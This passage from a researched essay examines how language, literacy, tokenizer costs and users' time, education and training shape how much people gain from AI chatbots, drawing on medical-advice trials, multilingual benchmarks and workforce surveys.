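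The latest models may have largely overcome the problem in diagnosis. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports that, across 115,200 requests to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, the patient's register (style of speaking or writing) did not alter the diagnosis. It was an equivalence study, which tests whether any difference is too small to matter, so it provides stronger evidence than a study that merely fails to find a gap. However, each request included the patient's age band, sex, hospital department, main complaint and history of the illness. The finding therefore applies to patients whose story has already reached the model in an organised form. A stable diagnosis also doesn't guarantee stable advice about whether to stay at home.

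Research on writing tasks still finds a gap. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests written in Chinese, such as for help with an email or a story, and used a language model to translate them into better and worse English. They varied the content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) on a four-level scale. 34 freely downloadable models answered a sample of 5,000 prompts, and another model scored the answers out of five, using a good translation of the original request for reference.

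The replies contained few spelling or grammar errors however poor the prompt was, but they tended to mirror its organisation and vocabulary, so someone who wants an email that hides their weak English may not get one. Overall quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each level of improvement in an aspect of the prompt, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If each level adds the same amount, going from the worst to the best level in the aspect that mattered most would add about 0.42 points, twice the gain from the larger model.

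Content and mechanics mattered most, but weak content may not be a language problem. The instructions for the lowest content level called for vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas, so part of the effect may come from missing information. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meanings, better spelling and vocabulary still went with better answers, but better grammar went with worse ones. A clear request in clumsy English may therefore get an answer almost as good as one in polished English would.

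These results can coexist with the finding on diagnosis. A diagnosis depends mainly on the facts in the request, whereas a story or email also depends on style, which a model partly takes from the prompt. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test the strongest commercial models, and their second-language English came from a machine. They scored only the first reply, so a user might reach an equally good result by asking again, but they count the additional turns, time and effort as a cost in itself. (Writing in Chinese would avoid the need for fluent English, but may have costs of its own.)

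### Facts that never reach the model

The best evidence on missing facts comes from an Oxford trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. One scenario described a student who develops a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends.

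Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses.

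The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

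The table shows where the correct conditions disappeared.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop between the first two rows happened during the conversation, before participants wrote their answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also contributed to the drop, sometimes by misreading a message or focusing on a minor detail.

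Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only one participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Either could have typed "suddenly", but it was hard to know that this detail mattered.

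Unlike the assistant in the Argentine office task, the Oxford models had to get the facts from participants, who had them in writing but had to decide which ones to pass on. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details. A written task may therefore help less when the user has to give the model the facts.

Models differ in how much accuracy they lose when a prompt leaves out information. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o stayed fairly accurate whichever type of information was missing, while Claude 3.5 Haiku became less accurate when patient data was incomplete. GPT-4o's accuracy did fall when the prompt included someone else's confidently stated opinion.

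Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with people using 2026 models. More medical knowledge alone could hardly help models name conditions, since the 2024 models already named them correctly about 95 percent of the time when they had all the facts. To do better, a newer model would have to get more of those facts from the patient. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on patients' accounts that unfolded step by step. When the right move was to ask for more information, models with brief instructions did so only 33.5 percent of the time, and often recommended care too early instead.

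Many tests of medical AI can't detect this problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that they start from a finished description of the case, after somebody has already worked out what to report. Simulated patients don't solve this. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

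### Good answers that people can't recognise

The drop between the last two rows of the Oxford table is just as large. About half the time when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, the participant left it out of the final answer. Some participants may have listed only the condition they thought most likely, since they named 1.33 on average while the models suggested 2.21. But choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have worked almost as well, since 34.0 percent of the suggested conditions were correct, compared with 38.7 percent of those the participants listed.

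Some mistakes are easy to spot. One model gave a participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, which most people in Britain would recognise as wrong. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis is harder to spot. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others steered the conversation away from a mistake, so lay people can sometimes correct a model.

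The trial shows that ordinary adults often leave out facts and fail to recognise good answers, but it doesn't show that people who write with difficulty do worse than others. Bean and colleagues recruited a cross-section of English-speaking British adults. Participants had to read a three-part scenario before they could begin, so probably few had the lowest literacy levels. The researchers recorded education and English fluency, but their main results don't separate participants by either. People who find writing slow are likely to leave out more facts, because they have more reason to keep a message short, and people who find reading slow are likely to miss more good answers, because they have more trouble comparing several suggestions.

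Education may not be enough to recognise a good answer either. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five doctors rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The doctors saw clear differences between the chatbots and rated ChatGPT's replies as the most accurate and complete. The lay people rated all three favourably and about equally, although all of them had a degree or were studying for one. With so few raters, the result is tentative. The study also found that lay people tended to have more trouble understanding the ChatGPT replies that doctors judged more accurate and complete, so someone at Level 1 might be unable to read the best answer.

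## What does it cost to ask in a language other than English?

Writing in their own language spares people the work of composing English, but the same request then usually costs more to process, and the answer may be worse. The extra cost comes from the tokenizer, a program that cuts the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, before the model processes the request. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, or a fraction of one character. AI companies commonly charge businesses that build on their models by the token.

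### Why some languages split into more pieces

To build a tokenizer, developers usually start with a vocabulary of the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. A program then finds the two units that most often appear side by side in a large collection of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and searches again, treating the pair as one unit. In English text, "t" and "h" might merge into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". The process stops when the vocabulary reaches a set size, about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o.

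A tokenizer gives strings that are frequent in its training text their own tokens and builds rare ones from smaller pieces. Because that text is mostly English, English strings are more likely to get their own tokens. English also has an advantage because each of its letters takes one byte, while characters in other scripts can take up to four.

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from GPT-4's tokenizer. "Have a great day!" takes five tokens in English, eight in Portuguese and nine in Italian. One word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes nine tokens, while the English word takes one. A tokenizer's vocabulary also depends on which texts the developers happened to collect. GPT-2, an older model, used one token for the Japanese name of the ice-cream chain Baskin Robbins but three for the common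 character meaning "to say".

Training a tokenizer on more text in a language reduces the number of tokens that language needs, up to a point. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) trained small tokenizers on mixtures of French and English. French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English for the same content when the mixture contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when it was a quarter French. Raising the French share to three quarters reduced French tokens by only another 2.3 percent and increased English tokens by 3.8 percent. But in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that some scripts still needed more tokens than others when the tokenizers were trained on the same content in each language, so the amount of text isn't the only cause.

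### What three times the tokens costs

A language's token premium, as researchers call it, is the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number it needs in English. Suppose a question takes 800 tokens in English and its answer takes 400. At GPT-4o's list price of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the exchange costs 0.6 cents. In a language with a premium of 3, the same exchange takes 2,400 and 1,200 tokens and costs 1.8 cents.

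The premium also reduces how much text fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. A 128,000-token window holds about a third as much text in this language as in English, the equivalent of about 43,000 English tokens. Users wait longer for replies, because the model writes them token by token.

An extra 1.2 cents hardly matters to one person, but it matters to an organisation that runs a chatbot for thousands. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) estimates that a customer-support bot with 100,000 exchanges of this size on GPT-4o would cost about $600 a month in English, $940 in Hindi and $3,000 in Odia, a language of eastern India. These are illustrations rather than real bills, and they leave out any fixed instructions in English; including those would narrow the gap.

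Users of free and flat-rate services don't see such a bill, but they can still get less from the service. Ahia and colleagues noted in 2023 that free tiers often limited daily use to a small number of tokens, so speakers of a language that needs more tokens for the same text would reach the limit after fewer questions. A service may also drop the start of a long conversation sooner, so the user has to repeat facts. A repair letter like Owen's wouldn't come near the limit in any language, but a bundle of tenancy documents might. A developer facing five times the cost per user could also choose a cheaper model or not offer the language at all.

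Running a free model on one's own computer avoids fees, but Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) point out in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* that a language that needs more tokens still brings slower replies and uses more memory. In their sample of 120 short texts about fixing computer programs, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with the tokenizers of two older downloadable models. A student who writes in Bengali and runs one of these models to avoid fees may therefore need a better computer.

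Long conversations can widen the gap. Google doubles the price per input token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a long task in which the user's software resends the whole history at every turn. The French version passed the threshold at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although French needed only 1.41 times as many tokens.

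### From 2023 to 2026

Petrov and colleagues compared 17 tokenizers in 2023 and found that all of them put some languages at a large disadvantage. GPT-4's tokenizer needed about 1.5 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic, nearly 12 times as many for Burmese and 15 times as many for Shan. Also in 2023, Ahia and colleagues studied 22 languages and found that speakers of several would pay up to five times as much as English speakers. These speakers also tended to live where people could least afford it.

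Ahia and colleagues found that the quality of answers can suffer too. ChatGPT usually did better when the prompt included worked examples of the task, but its context window at the time held only 4,096 tokens. For most test questions on summarising news in Telugu and Amharic, that left no room for even one example. Context windows are now far larger, so this problem has mostly gone.

Newer tokenizers have cut many premiums sharply. Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens in 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into Indian languages. The table shows some of the premiums, including those for a tokenizer from Sarvam AI, which builds models for Indian languages.

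| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Hindi and Tamil speakers gained a great deal from OpenAI's newer tokenizer, while Santali speakers lost slightly. Santali has its own script, Ol Chiki, but the last column shows that a language written in it need not have a high premium. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet, yet its premium hardly varies, so a familiar script doesn't guarantee a low premium.

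The price per token can matter more than the premium. By the same estimate, the support bot would cost about $54 a month in Odia on Sarvam 105B, less than a tenth of what it would cost in English on GPT-4o. But Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers, and a business that saves money this way may get a weaker model.

Serval found that the median of 124 translations needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as the English original, depending on which of six current tokenizers was used. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, ranged from 2.4 times as many tokens with Google's Gemma 3 to 14.3 times as many with Mistral's tokenizer. Simplified Chinese needed 5 percent fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek's tokenizer.

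*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that, with GPT-5's tokenizer, African languages need a median of 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English, rising to 7.4 times for Amharic and 8.9 times for Bambara in the N'Ko script. Because these ratios compare tokens per word instead of per sentence, they overstate the extra cost for languages such as Xhosa and Kinyarwanda, which put into one word what English spreads over several and so need fewer words to say the same thing.

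Users have sometimes been able to avoid the premium by changing how they type. Many Indians write Hindi in Latin letters, which cut the number of tokens by 60 percent with GPT-4's tokenizer. Latin letters make almost no difference with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and they add about a fifth with Sarvam's. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers, now advises using a language's native script for the best results. Someone who learned to type in Latin letters to save money would have to unlearn the habit, just as users of image generators had to adapt their prompts to a new model.

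### How much worse are the answers?

The strongest models score almost as well on exam questions in other languages as they do in English. Anthropic gives each Claude model's score on a translated multiple-choice test as a percentage of the same model's score in English. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4 percent in Hindi, 99.2 percent in Swahili and 98.5 percent in Yoruba. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 96.6, 94.0 and 87.0 percent. A Yoruba speaker therefore loses much more by choosing the small model than an English speaker does. These scores come from the models' highest effort setting, so the gaps may be larger in everyday use.

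*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 12 Southeast Asian languages and found the same contrast between large and small models. In eight languages with little text online, such as Lao and Javanese, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 96.4 percent of school maths problems, compared with 99.2 percent in English. Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model from 2024, fell from 93.2 percent in English to 36.2 percent in those eight languages. The researchers told the models to reason in the language of the question, so the gaps may be larger than a user would see if the models could reason in English.

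AI models carry reasoning from one language to another better than they carry facts. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, measured how much of a model's ability in one language carries over to others, on a scale where 1 means all of it. On a maths test, the median rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones, and on a test of reasoning with general knowledge it rose from 0.75 to 0.93. They found no such progress on a third test, in which models answer questions in one language about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist only in another. This gap can hurt English speakers too, when they ask about something covered only in another language's Wikipedia. A model that can search the web may avoid much of the problem, but the test didn't allow searching.

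Even when the answers are equally good, a model may use more reasoning to reach them in languages other than English. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini models wrote about 5 percent more reasoning for maths questions in other languages than in English, and 15 to 20 percent more in most other settings. Where a company charges for reasoning by the token, this adds to the tokenizer's premium.

The gaps are larger on tasks with many steps. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) took tasks for an assistant on a simulated phone, such as finding emails and arranging meetings, and translated them into ten languages, including Spanish, German, Hindi and Japanese. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

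| Model | Solved in English | Solved in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% |

Claude's success rate on a single attempt was 14 percentage points lower outside English than in English. The gap was 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, which understates the difference for a user who tries only once, and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed. Claude could often do the task in other languages but did it less reliably, so users have more to check.

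Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 55 percent of Claude's gap to the model, 35 percent to translation and 10 percent to faulty grading. By that estimate, the model accounts for roughly 8 of the 14 points on a single attempt. The researchers used another AI model to translate the tasks, and its mistakes made some tasks impossible. In one, a request for calendar events with "titles" beginning with "Research" became a request about job titles in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

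*XLGoBench* (2026) suggests that exams and longer tasks may give such different impressions because a test that is easy for a model makes it look equally good in every language. On puzzles of adjustable difficulty, models scored close to 100 percent in every language when the puzzles were simple. Gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty and were largest for Tamil and Telugu.

Someone choosing a chatbot can't learn much from a list of supported languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) compared several leading models and found that claims of broad support were least informative for the languages that are hardest for models. The best model also varied by task, with GPT-5.4 leading in translation and Claude Opus 4.6 in writing correct code from requests in different languages.

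The evidence that tokenizers cause poor answers is weak. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested 10 models in 16 African languages and found lower accuracy where words split into more tokens, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. A language with little text online tends to get both a poor tokenizer and a model trained on little of it, so heavy splitting and low accuracy would occur together even if splitting words did no harm.

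### Whether to switch to English

Suppose Owen's neighbour Rina speaks Bengali at home and writes English slowly. If she asks in English for a repair letter, she has to translate her wishes first, and her request may be vaguer as a result, as can happen with second-language English generally. If she writes in Bengali, she can easily explain that the boiler also heats her baby's room, but she will use about 1.7 times as many tokens and may get a slightly poorer answer.

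With one of the strongest models, Bengali is probably the better choice for Rina. Claude Fable 5.2's score in Bengali is 99.2 percent of its score in English, and forgetting a single fact while writing in English could easily do more harm than that difference. English makes more sense with a small model, or for someone whose language the model handles badly. Rina's landlord reads English, so even if she writes her request in Bengali, she would have to ask for an English letter and check it in her weaker language. She could ask for a Bengali translation to check, but a mistake in the translation could hide a mistake in the letter.

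The system can do some of the switching to English. Han and colleagues found that models reasoned and summarised better when they worked through English than in the language of the question, especially for languages with little text online. A developer can include this step in a chatbot's instructions so that the user can keep writing in Lao.

Having the same model translate the question into English and the answer back does not save tokens in a single exchange. The model still has to process the question and generate the answer in the user's language, as well as an English version of each. Only a user who translates without the model's help avoids the extra tokens her language requires, and that takes her own time.

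### What early users did

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examines which languages people chose when they used Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot. Daepp, of Microsoft Research, and Slaughter, of the University of Washington, sampled up to 250 users per country between April and September 2024, for a total of 54,841 people and 686,722 conversations across 227 countries and territories. A language model sorted the conversations by purpose, and another program identified the language.

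Schoolwork was the most common main use in two thirds of countries, and it was more common in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.64 with income per person). Leisure use was more common in richer countries (a correlation of 0.69). Studies of the early internet, by contrast, found that disadvantaged people used it more for entertainment.

In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally higher than the estimated share of the population that knows English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower. Daepp and Slaughter compared how often people used each language with how well 15 models scored on an exam translated into it. Languages with scores below about 65 percent were typically less than a hundredth as common in the conversations as English. Above that level, use rose with the score. The average score was 64.6 percent for languages of Europe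 and the Americas, 58.1 percent for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 percent for the five African languages tested.

People may have switched to English because the chatbot answered badly in their own language. The study's findings fit this explanation, but Daepp and Slaughter acknowledge that they can't establish it because they only observed what people did. Early users may instead have known more English than their neighbours. Schoolwork could also be a cause, since students taught in English will probably ask about their lessons in English however good the chatbot's Swahili is.

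The sample also leaves out anyone with fewer than five conversations. Someone who tried the chatbot in Amharic, got a poor answer and never came back would not appear in it, so the study could miss the people the language gap hurt most. There may be many of them. Daepp and Slaughter cite research that found adoption about 20 percent lower than expected in countries where most people speak languages with little text online, even after accounting for income, demographics and internet access.

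Poor tokenization of a language may be both a cause and a result of people writing in English instead. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that Hindi, Bengali and Urdu are poorly tokenized despite having many speakers, and suggests that this may be partly because people write online in English to reach a wider audience. If so, each person who sensibly switches to English leaves developers slightly less text for improving the other language. Castro and colleagues describe a similar spiral for people with unusual wishes.

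Daepp and Slaughter warn against treating the language gap as a lack of skill, because that would leave users to solve it by learning English. They propose using the release of better models as a natural experiment. If people began to write more in their own language after models improved at it, while speakers of languages without such improvement kept using English, poor model quality would be a much more convincing explanation for the switch to English.

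## Who has the time, money and practice to explain?

Whichever language Rina writes in, she has to find time to describe the broken boiler and read the reply. Using AI saves time only if explaining the task and checking the result take less time than doing the task without it. Suppose a repair letter takes 30 minutes to write without AI. A housing adviser who has often asked a chatbot for such letters spends 4 minutes explaining and 5 checking, so she saves 21 minutes. Owen, who wants to do it properly this time, spends 15 minutes explaining and 12 checking, so he saves 3.

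The gap depends on Owen and the adviser writing equally fast by hand. If Owen would need an hour, he saves 33 minutes by using AI, more than the adviser does. People who are slow at prompting can still gain a lot from AI if they are even slower at the task itself.

Failed drafts hurt Owen more because he spends more time getting each one. If one draft in five is useless and has to be replaced by hand, the adviser saves an average of 15 minutes per draft, while Owen loses 3. She breaks even when 30 percent of drafts are usable, but he needs 90 percent.

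Owen could also skip the checking, which would save him 15 minutes instead of 3. Someone in a hurry has a strong reason to do this, and Owen may never connect a mistake in the letter with the check he skipped.

### Effort that pays off only with repetition

Some of the effort is needed only once. A person can write standing instructions, such as a description of her work, her preferred tone and a list of facts to include, and reuse them for every similar task. If writing them takes F minutes and she uses them n times, the writing time averages F/n minutes per use.

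Say that an hour spent on standing instructions would cut Owen's explaining from 15 minutes to 3, with checking still at 12.

| Number of letters | Share of the hour per letter | Minutes saved per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −45 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 14.4 |

He needs five letters just to match the 3 minutes he saved without the instructions. A housing adviser may write five in a week, and she prepares during hours her employer pays for. Her colleagues can use the same instructions, which raises n further. Owen's boiler might break once in several years, and by then a new model may call for different instructions. (A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may spare him some of this work.)

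A flat subscription also costs more per task for people who use it less. At £20 a month, someone with a hundred tasks would pay 20p for each, and someone with two would pay £10.

Learning to use AI also takes time at first. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes a representative American survey from November 2025. Among workers who had used AI in their current job in the past year, 19 percent said that tasks took longer because they were still learning. Someone who repeats the same tasks can expect to make up that time later.

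### How much time people say they save

Most recent users say that AI saves them time overall. In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau asked workers who had used AI in the last week how many more hours they would have needed that week without it (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). A quarter said less than one, 31 percent said one to two, and 30 percent said three or more. Ten percent said they had saved no time, and 3 percent said they had needed extra time. The bureau would not have asked people who lost time and gave up on AI before that week.

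The time savings from AI are very unequal. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults online in the summer of 2026, including 20,275 workers. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Half of the hours saved went to 8 percent of workers.

Among workers with a graduate degree, 59 percent saved at least an hour a week with AI, compared with 20 percent of high-school graduates. Most of this gap comes from who uses AI at all: 74 percent of the graduate-degree group used it monthly for work, compared with 30 percent of high-school graduates. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second suggests that about 80 percent of users with a graduate degree saved an hour or more, compared with about 67 percent of users who had only finished high school. This comparison leaves out people who decided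 that AI wasn't worth the trouble, so it probably understates how much the effort differs between the groups.

Lazer and colleagues also valued each saved hour by household income and found that 10 percent of workers accounted for 68 percent of the total value. By that measure, an hour saved by a cleaner is worth less than an hour saved by a lawyer, although the cleaner may need it more.

All these figures are people's own estimates, and Lazer and colleagues did not draw a random sample. More importantly, a net saving of two hours doesn't show how long someone spent explaining and checking. There is no direct evidence on how that time differs between richer and poorer people, or between people with more and less free time. The Argentine office experiment came closest, because the researchers timed everyone on the same task, but the boss's email already contained most of the explanation.

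### Does practice make people better at it?

If practice reduces the time needed to explain, people who start early gain a growing advantage. Anthropic (2026) looked for this in *Learning curves*, a March report based on a million conversations with Claude from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a "10% higher success rate" than newer users. Claude judged success from the transcripts.

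That headline figure is presumably a relative increase, because the raw difference was about 5 percentage points. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared longstanding and newer users on the same narrowly defined tasks, such as valuing a company. It rose to about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, which means longstanding users had roughly one more successful conversation in every 25.

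Learning could explain this. Longstanding users went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. Potts and Sudhof found the same habit among fluent users of ChatGPT. But Anthropic compared people who had joined at different times, rather than following the same people as they gained experience.

Early users may have been better at writing requests from the start. A programmer who signed up in 2023 may write clearer requests than someone who joined last month, even on the same kind of task. Anthropic also acknowledges that the data leave out people who signed up and then stopped using Claude. If half of all new users succeeded 50 percent of the time, the other half succeeded 80 percent of the time, and nobody improved, new users would average 65 percent. If half of the less successful group then left within six months, those who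 remained would average 70 percent, a difference of 5 points without any learning.

Payment is another possible explanation. Anthropic does not list paid accounts among its adjustments, and longstanding users may be more likely to have one. An old account also doesn't guarantee practice, since its owner may open it once a month. The finding is compatible with a modest benefit from experience, but it can't show how much of the 4 points people would gain by practising for six months.

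### Who gets the practice

In surveys with quite different questions, people with more schooling use AI more. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) reports census figures for adults who had used AI in the previous two months. The U.S. Census Bureau collected these data in June 2025 and released them ten months later (*New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* gives figures for workers who used generative AI in their job during one month of 2025.

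| Survey | What counted as use | Lower education group | Higher education group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, June 2025 (Bailey) | In the previous two months | 33% (no high-school diploma) | 75% (bachelor's degree) |
| Federal Reserve, 2025 | At work, in the previous month | 10% (high school or less) | 43% (graduate degree) |
| Liberty Street Economics, November 2025 | At work, in the previous year | 22.9% (no college degree) | 58.7% (college degree) |
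| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | For work, at least monthly | 30% (high school) | 74% (graduate degree) |

Income shows a similar pattern. In the census data, 77 percent of adults in households earning $150,000 or more reported using AI, compared with 42 percent in households earning under $25,000. These figures cover use by the household, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*. A parent whose teenager uses a chatbot for homework could count as a user without having any practice, and larger households have more chances to include a user. The New York Fed survey avoids this problem because workers answered about their own jobs. It found a wider gap, with AI use at 15.9 percent among those earning under $50,000 and 66.3 percent among those earning over $200,000.

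The kind of job people have only partly explains how much practice they get with AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a national sample of American workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. In most occupations, fewer than half of the workers used it, so people doing very similar work get very different amounts of practice. Workers in some occupations used AI more than forecasts based on their tasks had predicted, and those occupations tended to give workers a lot of autonomy. The Federal Reserve found the same pattern among individuals. Of employees who often or always chose how to complete their tasks, 30 percent used AI, compared with 20 percent of those with less control.

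That may help explain why employees who use AI regularly are more likely to have good jobs. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), which covers more than 17,000 workers, judges jobs on pay, safety, chances to develop, a say in decisions, and working conditions such as a manageable workload and control over how work gets done. By this standard, 41 percent of workers have a quality job. The share is 52 percent among employees who use AI at least weekly and 32 percent among those who never use it.

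*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) adds that 28 percent of employees in the study use AI weekly. Combined, the figures put weekly use at roughly 36 percent among people in quality jobs and 23 percent among everyone else. The study doesn't show that AI improved anyone's job. A manageable workload and control over one's methods are part of the definition of a quality job, and a person needs both to spend twenty minutes trying out a prompt.

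But Bailey describes an Anthropic survey of 81,000 Claude users in which low-wage workers, like high earners, reported large productivity gains, often because AI let them do things they previously couldn't. The respondents already used Claude, so they don't represent low-wage workers in general. Still, the results suggest that those who get past the initial effort and expense can do well.

### Training and free time in Italy

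For *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, including 373 who had not used a chatbot in the past year. Graduates' odds of being users (the number of users divided by the number of non-users) were 1.7 times those of people without a degree, after adjusting for age, gender, region and economic status. People who placed themselves in a higher economic bracket had a similar advantage over those in a lower one.

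People who had used older tools were also more likely to use chatbots. Savoldi and colleagues asked about five such tools, including machine translation and voice assistants, and each one a person had used multiplied the odds of using a chatbot by nearly 1.9. Someone who had used none of them would start with less practice and probably less confidence.

About 40 percent of the non-users either didn't know about chatbots or felt unable to use them, and 70 percent of this group wanted help with understanding and using them. The other 60 percent chose not to use chatbots or saw no use for them. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that this can be sensible, and cite American research in which chatbots worked better for writing and coding than for care planning and household tasks. Someone who spends most of the day on care and household tasks may save too little time with AI to justify explaining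 what they want.

Among users, those with some training in AI used chatbots more often for learning, creating content and finding ideas. Training made no clear difference to how often they looked up information or chatted for fun. About half of users had no training, compared with 76 percent of non-users. But "training" included watching tutorials on one's own, so it partly measures interest and spare time. Literacy scores were based on people's ratings of their own knowledge, and training raised women's scores less than men's, which may reflect confidence as much as competence.

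Women were less likely to use chatbots than men with similar characteristics, and the gap grew with age. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to use them among people aged 18 to 34, and 17 points less likely among those over 65. Savoldi and colleagues think care work is part of the reason. They cite research that people learn technology mainly by exploring it informally, which is easier at home than under pressure at work, and note that Italian women do a disproportionate share of caring and housework.

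That account of who has time to practise is plausible, but the survey did not measure free time. The larger gap among older people could come from decades of interrupted free time, or from growing up when fewer women were encouraged to use computers. The respondents were also volunteers, and 69 percent had degrees, compared with about 15 percent of the Italian population, so the researchers reasonably expect the gaps to be wider among Italians in general.

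The New York Fed figures suggest that free hours alone don't provide practice either. Part-time workers have more hours outside paid work, yet only 24.7 percent had used AI in their job, compared with 42.7 percent of full-time workers. Part-time jobs may involve fewer tasks suited to AI, and some part-time workers spend their remaining hours looking after someone.

### What employers pay for

An employer can take over nearly all of these costs by paying for the account, the training and the hours of trial and error, but many don't. In the New York Fed survey, 37 percent of employed people said their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11 percent said their employer prohibited them. More employers are now providing these tools. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that in the second quarter of 2026, 47 percent of American employees said their organisation had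 integrated AI tools, up from 41 percent a quarter earlier.

Employer support for using AI rises with education, as AI use does. The Federal Reserve found that 31 percent of workers with a graduate degree agreed that their employer encouraged them to use AI, compared with 8 percent of those with a high-school education or less. In the New York Fed survey, only 15.9 percent of employed respondents said their employer offered AI training, while 38 percent considered such training important.

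The economists asked people without this training what share of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job that offered a lot of it. Sixty-one percent would give up nothing, but the average was 11.4 percent of salary. Workers without a college degree were willing to give up significantly more than graduates, though they were less likely to have the training. People may overstate what they would give up when the question is hypothetical, but their answers count against the idea that less educated workers aren't interested in the training.

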